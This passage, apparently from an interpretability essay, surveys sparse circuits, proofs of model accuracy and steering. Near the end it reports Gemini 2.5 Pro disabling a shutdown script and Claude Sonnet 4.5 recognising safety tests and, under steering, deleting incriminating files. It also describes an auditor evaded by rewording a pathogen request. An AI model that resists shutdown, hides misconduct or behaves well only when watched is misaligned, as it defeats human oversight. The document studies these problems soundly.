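The flaw is that an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.1, the same as for the short simple list, so the model should predict one closing bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned model, and it did fail on long nested lists. They also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment above a simple list would raise the average and make the model close the list twice, which it did.

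Someone who had read only that the model "counts nesting depth" would not have predicted either failure. It is more faithful to say that the model measures how common opening brackets are. This description is hardly any longer, so in this case the added faithfulness made the explanation almost no harder to understand.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they average brackets too, although a different mechanism could fail in the same way.

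The finished diagram has only 7 nodes and 4 edges because Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed to repeat or amplify the same signal, and rescaled two values to compensate. The remaining channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and most of these edges play no part in the explanation. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

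### Small circuits that mislead

The correct predictions are good evidence for the account of the bracket circuit, and better evidence than passing the pruning test. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but some of these circuits did not match what the model was doing.

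Drori pruned a model to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence opening about a boy, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one about a girl. A circuit with about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time, while the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the circuit can't explain how the model does it. The pruning algorithm had created a new behaviour by choosing which nodes to switch off.

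Another experiment used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the sentences Drori used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second method and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender.

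Drori fixed the unwanted nodes at zero instead of at their averages because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have been more faithful, but using them led to circuits of around 100 nodes just for choosing between "he" and "she". The criticism is of the pruning method, and Drori doesn't take it as evidence against sparse training.

Gao and colleagues also accept that mean-ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values it takes on other texts, which vary much more than an average does. In early experiments, their circuits did much worse on this test. The factor of 16 was therefore measured under a fairly lenient standard of faithfulness. Nobody has yet shown whether sparse models keep the same advantage under a strict one. This is worth checking because the explanation of "The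 princess lost her" grew from 6 parts to 150 under adversarial testing.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied nonzero weights one at a time, without pruning. They asked whether a short rule could describe when each weight matters across all the text the model was trained on, not just one task.

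They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then looked at those places and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule said it mattered and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They also did the reverse, restoring it everywhere else. A rule's score is

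the smaller of (share repaired by following the rule) and (1 − share repaired by doing the opposite)

and a weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75. The rule also has to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that says "always" would repair everything. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Following it repaired all the damage, and doing the opposite repaired none.

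| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rules | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. On new text, the sparse model's share of explainable weights was about six times the dense model's. Rules need to be tested on new text because most of the dense models' apparently successful rules stopped working there. The exact percentages mean less than the ranking, because they changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules.

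Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have had a simple role that the rules couldn't express, because nearly all the rules depended only on the current token and its neighbours. For instance, no rule could express "inside a quotation".

A rule also states only when a weight matters, not what it does. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different incoming weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits. These nine descriptions are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but a reader still has to work out how they combine.

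### What the small circuits cost

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered nonzero weights of a sparse model don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues note that an H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion otherwise. Better software could reduce the gap, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones and rule out building frontier models this way.

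Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse training makes a network easier to read, but it takes more computation or makes the predictions worse. It therefore only partly removes the trade-off between faithfulness and understanding.

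Human effort is another limit. At one day per circuit, one researcher would need about 40 working years to catalogue 10,000 behaviours, and most behaviours are more complicated than closing a string. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of what these small models compute remain uninterpreted. Gao and colleagues would like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They expect the circuits for complex behaviours to be extremely large even if all goes well, and they acknowledge that some behaviours may have no simple description.

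### Bridges to dense models

A readable sparse model would be more useful if it could also explain a dense model that people already use. To link the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activity into the sparse model's at each layer and back.

Training encourages accurate translation. It also runs hybrids in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, and adjusts the sparse model until the hybrids predict much the same text as the dense model. A sparse model that reached the same answers through unrelated steps would do badly at this, because the dense model's later layers couldn't use its intermediate values. But each hybrid crosses only once, so training never tests combinations that switch back and forth.

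Gao and colleagues tried this on a dense model with four layers. They gave the dense and sparse models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and chose a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of mark. They calculated how this channel would change if the mark were single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, which "while True" should but "return True" should not. This also had the expected effect on the dense model, but the effect was weaker.

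The bridges that carried these changes are linear, so unlike the flexible translations that Sutter and colleagues warned about, they are too simple to perform the task themselves. The tests suggest that the two models represent these features in corresponding ways. They don't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit, and they cover only two hand-picked features. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged models on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, because covering everything a frontier model does would take too much compute.

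### Cheaper routes to sparsity

Other researchers have tried to make existing models sparse instead of training new ones. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further to use as few attention links between tokens as possible while keeping the loss below a fixed limit. Their largest model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B, ended up using 0.44% of its possible attention links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29.

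After sparse training, the circuits that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer had 5 to 97 times fewer attention links, depending on the model and task. GPT-2, for example, used 61 attention heads to copy a sequence of letters before sparse training and 9 after. This is by far the largest model in which sparse training has simplified circuits, and the method didn't require training a new model from scratch. But it leaves the perceptron layers dense, so much of the computation is as tangled as before. The simpler circuits also belong to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

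In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each weight matrix of an already trained model as the product of two sparse matrices. This creates intermediate units, each connected to only a few inputs and a few outputs. When they replaced all 48 attention and perceptron matrices in GPT-2 Small, the small errors added up and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The procedure used less than 1% as much text as training the sparse model.

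This is a large saving, but only about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The final adjustment also trained the rewritten model to predict text rather than to imitate GPT-2, so it may no longer compute its predictions the way GPT-2 does. In Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time. A unit with few connections can still lack a clear meaning. Yan and colleagues examined six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers or quantities, and the other two to grammar or names.

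A network can also have sparse activity while its weights stay dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which each perceptron layer has 8,192 neurons but only 8 can be active at a time. To test whether the neurons were understandable, they had a language model describe each one and use the description to guess which passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for chance. The median circuit for 15 individual predictions had 12 neurons, not counting attention.

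The dense model had only 1,024 neurons per layer, so getting understandable neurons took eight times the width. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to measure more generally how much extra width is needed. In their fitted formula, making the layers about 2.3 times as wide offsets the loss in prediction quality from cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8. If the same held for large language models, developers could make neurons more readable by adding width, without making predictions worse.

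## Does the reader of the explanation have to be a person?

Even in a sparse network, the explanation of a complicated behaviour may be very long, so it matters how much a reader can follow. Interpretability researchers usually count features or edges instead of testing readers. A few experiments have tested people, using models much simpler than neural networks so that the researchers could control exactly what each person saw.

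### What slows people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, timed people as they used short lists of rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited an alien in various conditions. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed results from the 367 who met their conditions, which mainly involved passing practice questions.

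Each extra line of rules added about one second to response time, and each extra item in a rule's conclusion added about two. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules used more than once, added about six seconds. Repeating a single condition in more rules had no clear effect. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed.

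People took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer when the rules defined each combination once, as a named concept, than when the rules spelled it out in full every time. The named version would usually do better on description length, because defining a repeated phrase once shortens the text. The result suggests that people could be slow to use dictionaries of features, which contain thousands of new concepts. However, each question introduced its own concepts, so participants had to learn them and had no time to gain from knowing them. A researcher who works with the same features for months might benefit much more from the names.

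The kind of question mattered more than the length of the rules. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer, and made more mistakes, when working out whether changing one fact would change an answer than when predicting an answer. Researchers ask the same sort of what-if question when they ablate part of a network.

People who can predict a model's output may still miss its errors. In four experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, but both versions predicted almost identical prices.

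People who saw the formula with two features were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who had the hidden version with eight features, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The formula also added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that number corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't.

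Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. The difference disappeared when people estimated the price themselves before seeing the model, and also when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. The experimenters had found the model's weakness by reading the formula and noticing how much each bathroom added to the price. So transparency helped experts who were looking for errors, but not laypeople who were busy with another task.

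In both studies, the explanations were entirely accurate. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) varied the accuracy too. Its 17 participants listened to songs chosen by a program that combined 100 decision trees. Some participants saw a sample of the real trees, some saw a single tree that imitated them, and some saw one rule about one property of the song, such as its loudness. The study separately varied how much of the program the explanation covered.

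The researchers had expected medium levels of accuracy and completeness to work best, but most people in that group had some of the poorest understanding. Three of the four highest scores came from people given the most accurate and complete explanation. Accurate explanations that left out a lot produced some of the worst scores. The three people who trusted their explanation least were all in the group that saw only one rule, and one person in that group couldn't see why loudness kept appearing in it.

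This is weak evidence because each group had only four or five people, and even the fullest explanation fitted on a few sheets of paper. But it suggests that cutting down an explanation can make it harder to understand. One of the most useful sheets was an overview of the whole process. People seldom looked at it, but it helped half of its readers describe the process correctly.

The way an explanation presents its details may also matter. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people criticised a tool that recommended real estate. Those who could open a detailed explanation step by step wrote the best criticisms, and found the task about as demanding as those who had only a summary did. Showing the same details all at once did not consistently beat the summary. People preferred the summaries, even though the step-by-step explanation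 helped them more.

### Dividing the reading among many people

Lage and colleagues mention that people remember the letters CIAFBINSA more easily if they read them as CIA, FBI and NSA. Engineers group details in a similar way on a much larger scale. Someone who writes a program for a computer chip doesn't have to think about transistors, and someone who designs the chip's adding circuit only needs to know what inputs it will receive and what outputs it must produce. Together the engineers understand the chip, although none of them knows every detail. Likewise, an organisation could understand an explanation of a network that is far too long for one person.

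Dividing a network into groups of parts can greatly reduce the work of checking how the parts interact. Suppose a network has 10,000 parts, any two of which might interact, which makes about 50 million pairs to check. If the parts form 100 groups of 100, and the groups affect one another only as wholes, there are 4,950 pairs inside each group and 4,950 pairs of groups. A team of 101 people could then check 4,950 pairs each, for a total of 1% of the original work.

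For this to work, each group would have to influence the others through only a few quantities that a person could describe. Otherwise, the reader of one group would need to know what happens inside the rest. The descriptions would also have to stay accurate on new inputs and when combined with each other. Engineers design chips to meet these conditions, but training does not specifically select for them. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the obvious groupings, such as attention heads and layers, are often the wrong ones.

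The design of the network may make a difference. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three kinds of circuit in six language models. In models with grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share some of their calculations to save memory, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and stayed the same across inputs. In models of similar size without this sharing, the circuits were more spread out and varied with the input. The tidier circuits were a side effect of a design that developers had adopted for efficiency. But a head that contains most of one circuit may also do other jobs, so a reader couldn't necessarily treat it as a self-contained part of the network.

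*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much features interfere with one another in a small model that writes stories. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one dictionary to reconstruct many layers at once. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the combined input from all features. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 92% with 25% more reconstruction error.

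This is encouraging because the penalty changed only the dictionary, so the same network could be described with much more independent features. But the crosscoders preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's predictions and only 13% of the last layer's, so many interactions may be in the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

Dividing the work also creates a new risk that every reader does their job well but nobody notices a dangerous behaviour, because it arises from several groups that each look harmless.

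### Letting machines read

A language model can read more text in a day than a person can in a year, and language models already do much of the routine reading in interpretability. For example, they label each feature by summarising what the texts that activate it have in common, which no team of people could do for a dictionary of 16 million features.

The labels are useful only if inputs with the same meaning activate the same features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes an auditor, which could be a person or a program, blocking a request because the features it activates most strongly are labeled as being about growing a pathogen. When someone rewords the request slightly, the strongest features are labeled as being about workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through.

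Ladner and Althoff tested this on models from five families. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 11 of a sparse autoencoder's 20 strongest features in place, on average across the layers. In Google's newer Gemma 2 2B, about 17 remained. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the numbers fell to about 5 and 14. The labels aren't the only cause of these changes, because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the single-word replacements. Synonyms from a dictionary also don't always fit the context, so some replacements may have changed the sentence's meaning.

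In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the whole job of explaining a circuit. They used 84 small transformers that earlier researchers had trained to follow known programs, so they could compare the agent's explanations with the correct ones. One of these transformers calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One part marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. The agent examined each part, proposed a hypothesis about it, wrote code that altered the network to test the hypothesis, and tried again if the test failed.

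The agents assigned up to 79% of the parts to the correct one of five general roles, whereas always choosing the most common role would have got 44% right. They correctly described the overall task for up to 83% of the networks. Their detailed descriptions of the parts were less reliable, with an average score of at most 0.59, where 0.5 means partially correct and 1 means correct. The stronger models usually started from reasonable hypotheses, and their failures came more often from incomplete tests or code that didn't run. Khan and colleagues also tried the agents on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, and the best one correctly explained 8 of the 10 parts of a circuit for adding three numbers.

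These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. But it is hard to measure how good an agent is when nobody knows the right answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with six published analyses by human researchers. The agent seemed competitive, but the language model behind it had apparently memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. An agent that designed its own experiments did no better overall than a language model that only read a fixed set of results.

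The human analyses weren't always right either. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts, that token got the most attention only 42% of the time. They therefore suggest a test that doesn't rely on human analyses. If an agent assigns two parts the same function, swapping them should make little difference to the network.

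The main objection to machine readers is that people have to trust them. Ordinary mistakes are manageable, since several agents can check one another and people can check a sample. The problem is more serious when researchers want to know whether AI systems are deceiving them, because an AI reader could have the same fault as the network it describes, and several copies of that reader might then all give the same false report.

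Whoever proposes an explanation, people don't have to take it on trust if a simple program can test its predictions. For example, if the explanation says that the network computes a partial sum, the program can overwrite that value and check whether the network gives the wrong answer that the explanation predicts. But such tests cover only the cases that someone chose, and the agents in Khan and colleagues' study struggled most with choosing good tests. A mathematical proof covers every case in its statement, and a simple program can check it line by line.

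### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy. Each transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

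The networks all work in much the same way. A single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention relative to each other number by e^1.24, or about 3.4. For the input 12, 50, 51 and 30, about 77% of the head's attention goes to 51 and 23% to 50, so the evidence for 51 is stronger.

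A proof about such a network has two parts. The first is a computation, C, that takes the network's weights and returns a number. The second is a general argument that this number is never higher than the network's real accuracy:

C(weights) ≤ accuracy, whatever the weights are

Running C on a particular network gives b, a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C, since the record of these operations is much longer than the general argument. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the real accuracy. At one extreme, the bound "the accuracy is at least 0%" needs no computation but gives no information. At the other, C can run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and return its exact accuracy.

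A good explanation lets C skip most of the inputs. For example, because the head's output is a weighted average of what it attends to, C doesn't have to check 12, 50, 51, 30 directly. It can check simpler sequences, such as 12, 12, 51, 30 and 50, 50, 51, 30, which contain at most one number besides the largest and the last. If the network gets all the relevant simpler sequences right, it must also get 12, 50, 51, 30 right. Many sequences share the same simpler ones, so C has far fewer cases to check.

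To shorten the proof further, C can ignore details that are unimportant according to the explanation, such as the small effect of a number's position. The guarantee has to hold whatever those details are, so C assumes the worst case for them. This is much harsher than ordinary ablation, which replaces them with an average. Because C assumes the worst case, a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

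| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Only two numbers at a time, with the worst case for the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, yet it guarantees nearly the same accuracy. Making it another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points. As with other explanations of networks, the first simplifications lose little compared with the later ones.

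A better explanation can improve the guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose two parts of the network both depend on the largest number. If C looks for the worst case of each part separately, it may use 20 as the largest number in one part and 51 in the other, which is impossible. Gross and colleagues knew which parts hardly varied, and they used this to avoid most of the loss in the guarantee from such combinations. Without this step, the proof in the last row would have guaranteed only 34.9%.

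They also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention came closer to the simple pattern in the explanation, in which only the size of each number matters. Tightness can therefore be used to measure faithfulness, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the method so highly.

### When small errors add up

Longer calculations are much harder to bound, and this was a problem even in these networks, which have one layer and no perceptrons. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole table has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

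The gap between typical and worst cases grows with the number of errors. If a million independent errors are each +1 or −1, they mostly cancel out, and their sum is typically around 1,000, but in the worst case it is a million. To prove that the worst case doesn't happen, someone has to explain why the errors cancel, and for leftover noise there may be no explanation shorter than the full calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is often true of neural networks.

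Later work has made some progress on small problems. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, researchers who studied networks that had learned group operations, a class of tasks that includes modular addition, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee at the same length. The paper also outlines how a program could build a proof from a crosscoder, so that nobody would have to write one by hand for each network. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

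error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound is about 10 after 10 layers and more than 10 million after 30. With present crosscoders, this method gives useful bounds within a single perceptron layer but none for a whole model.

Ladner and Althoff aim for a narrower guarantee, which limits how much a dictionary can differ from one layer of a model. They take a sentence, define a region around it that includes every version with words replaced by synonyms, and calculate the largest possible reconstruction error in that region. When they retrained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 to reduce this error, the guaranteed limit on it fell by about 90%, and the autoencoder used 81% fewer features at a time. But they could prove only that 2 or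 3 of the 20 strongest features would stay the same throughout the region, perhaps because GPT-2 is so sensitive to wording. The method also can't yet track a region through a whole model, so they had to define a new one at each layer.

### Explanations that nobody has to understand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, has argued for dropping the requirement that a person can understand the explanation. ARC thinks human understanding is a bottleneck that will get worse as networks grow. An algorithm could instead search for a formal explanation, perhaps while the network is still training, for other programs to use. This explanation could be as long as the network itself, and would only have to be good enough for particular jobs, such as estimating how often the network will do something catastrophic, or raising an alarm when it produces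 a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason.

ARC also accepts explanations that aren't proofs. Its paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a network has two internal safeguards, each of which fails on one input in a thousand. A proof based only on these two rates must allow for the safeguards always failing together, so it can't guarantee a joint failure rate below one in a thousand. A heuristic argument would start with an estimate of one in a million and raise it if the explanation showed that both safeguards relied on the same feature.

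Gross and colleagues suggest this approach as a possible way to deal with accumulated errors, because errors that are presumed independent mostly cancel out. But the result is an estimate rather than a guarantee. If the search misses the shared feature, the estimate could be a thousand times too low, and few people would run enough tests to notice the error.

If ARC is right, people could judge some aspects of a network's safety without knowing how it works. They would still have to understand the claim that the explanation supports and trust the program that evaluates it. The claim is easy to write as a formula when the network's task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formula for "does not mislead its users", and a sound argument about the wrong formula could be dangerously reassuring. A formal explanation also covers only the properties that people think to check,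 and they might not have thought to check whether a paper label could make CLIP misclassify an apple.

Science would also lose something if people couldn't read the explanations. Sharkey and colleagues hope that people will learn new facts about the world, such as how proteins fold, from networks that outperform them. A program might use an unreadable explanation of such a network to predict the network's errors, but biologists would learn nothing about proteins from it.

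A person can sometimes learn from a proof by changing one step and seeing whether the guarantee still holds. Gross and colleagues noticed that replacing one part of their network with an average barely weakened the guarantee, and concluded that this part hardly depended on the last number in the sequence. They admit, though, that their proofs led to no fundamentally new insights.

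## Which goals can an explanation of human size meet?

Researchers already use explanations that leave out nearly everything a network does. How much an explanation can safely omit depends on its purpose and on how soon its user would notice a mistake. An engineer fixing a bug soon finds out whether the diagnosis was right, but a regulator who wrongly accepts that a model contains no mechanism for sabotage may not discover the mistake until the sabotage happens.

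| Goal | What the explanation can leave out | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary behaviour | Whatever seldom changes the output | Predictions fail on everyday inputs |
| Debugging | Everything unrelated to the fault | The repair doesn't work |
| Steering | Most of the mechanism, but not the other effects of the change | Side effects appear, sometimes only on new inputs |
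| Detecting a known property | Nearly all of the mechanism | Misses and false alarms on labelled examples |
| Discovering unexpected properties | A great deal, if people check every lead | False leads waste time, and misses stay hidden |
| Ruling out a rare dangerous behaviour | Nothing that could cause it | Perhaps only after the harm |

### Prediction and debugging

An explanation can leave out a lot and still predict a model's ordinary behaviour, because rare exceptions hardly affect the average. A company that wants to know how a model will handle most customer questions can use an explanation that is correct for 99 questions in 100.

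The explanation does have to hold for texts that its makers didn't study. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers, describe two explanations that didn't. In 2021, researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model. In a different set of texts, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to carry out one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons did worse at it, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

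Ordinary behaviour is also easy to study from outside, by running the model and generalising from its answers. Barez and colleagues report that AI agents doing this kind of work have so far gained no clear advantage from tools for reading a model's internals. A short explanation is good enough for this goal, but often unnecessary.

Debugging is a more promising goal. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The company's paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes how researchers found the cause with a tool of that name, which turns a model's activity at one token into a short passage of English. When the model replied in Russian, the passages suggested that its activity represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the question had been translated into English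 but the answer was still in the original language.

The passages left out how the model turned a guess about the user into a Russian sentence. The researchers didn't need to know this because they could check the training data. Similarly, the account of how a sparse model averages its brackets predicted real failures while omitting dozens of neurons.

Some bugs can be fixed without explaining the model's internals. Researchers at Google DeepMind looked into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down before it finished a list of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, the model always complied.

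### Steering and its side effects

Steering means changing a model's activity while it runs in order to change its behaviour. The usual recipe needs only a direction, which is a pattern of activity that stands for some property. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in that property, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences. They then add the result to the model's activity at each token, or subtract it:

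new activity = old activity − c × v

where v is the direction and c sets the strength. The recipe requires no account of how the model computes the property or what it does with it.

In the miniature network with two units, subtracting the quotation pattern, (1, 0), switches off the quotation check inside a quotation, as intended. But steering subtracts the same amount everywhere. On plain text, the activity becomes (−1, 0) when it should be (0, 0). The bracket check and the long-line check then both return 0.5, although the text has no brackets or long lines. Someone whose explanation covered only quotations could not have predicted this.

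So an explanation used for steering can leave out most of the mechanism, but not whatever else shares the direction. Researchers can find many side effects by testing, but it is harder to deal with the possibility that a direction will stop working on new material. Barez and colleagues review evidence that steering directions often do worse on tasks related to, but distinct from, the original one, and point out that no error message appears when a direction has stopped working. They also note that a plain written instruction often controls a model better than more invasive methods do.

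Permanent edits have similar problems. Early methods for rewriting single facts in a model's weights substantially damaged the model's general abilities, though newer methods do much less damage. The hand edit that made a small model write surprised emoticons also had more side effects than fine-tuning on hundreds of examples.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The best-known use of steering in a safety test concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence against the model just before an inspection. Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of them, but more than 80% of its answers included a remark that the situation looked like a test. The perfect score could therefore mean that the model behaves well in general, or only when it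 recognises a test.

To separate the two, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten came from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in turn and repeated the scenarios.

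Steering along every direction made the model mention being tested much less often. Some directions also made it misbehave. Without steering it never did, and with steering the rate was 0% or between 1% and 5% for most directions, and 8–9% at most. In one scenario, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files. Without steering, it had refused to delete them and hadn't mentioned a test when refusing, which suggests that recognising a test can affect behaviour even when the answer contains no sign of it.

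Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered away from ten random features at the same strength as the other autoencoder features. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved, which is good evidence that the content of the directions mattered.

The 8% figure may be an overestimate, though, because it is the highest of 14 noisy results. With only 100 scenarios, 8 failures are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. The figure also doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in normal use, since every scenario was designed to tempt it. And it is no higher than the rate for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

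The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests and that the model had also improved in other ways.

This explanation is extremely incomplete. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they didn't yet understand the mechanism. In an earlier version of the model, without steering, the autoencoder features accounted for only a small part of the variation in behaviour from one attempt to the next. The researchers couldn't fully rule out that some directions mixed test recognition with good behaviour itself, much as the quotation direction affects the bracket check. The steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning.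 Yet the experiment answered the useful question of whether the score of 0% could be taken at face value.

The question has since become more pressing. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

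### Detecting a known property

Sometimes people only need to know whether a property is present, for example whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a layer's activity and detects the property if the sum is above a threshold, as the quotation check in the miniature network does. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples labelled by people, so training can find a useful direction without anyone knowing what the rest of the activity means.

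Another way is to train a detector that uses only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. A person can look up what these features respond to, so this detector is easier to understand. Many researchers hoped it would also be more reliable, since a detector based on meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this and was disappointed. On detecting harmful intent, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline. The team had also predicted that detectors built from a few features would hold up better than ordinary probes on new kinds of data, and by and large they didn't. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. (There is at least one partial exception. Another group found that autoencoder features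 made better detectors of personal information, though not when all the text was in English.)

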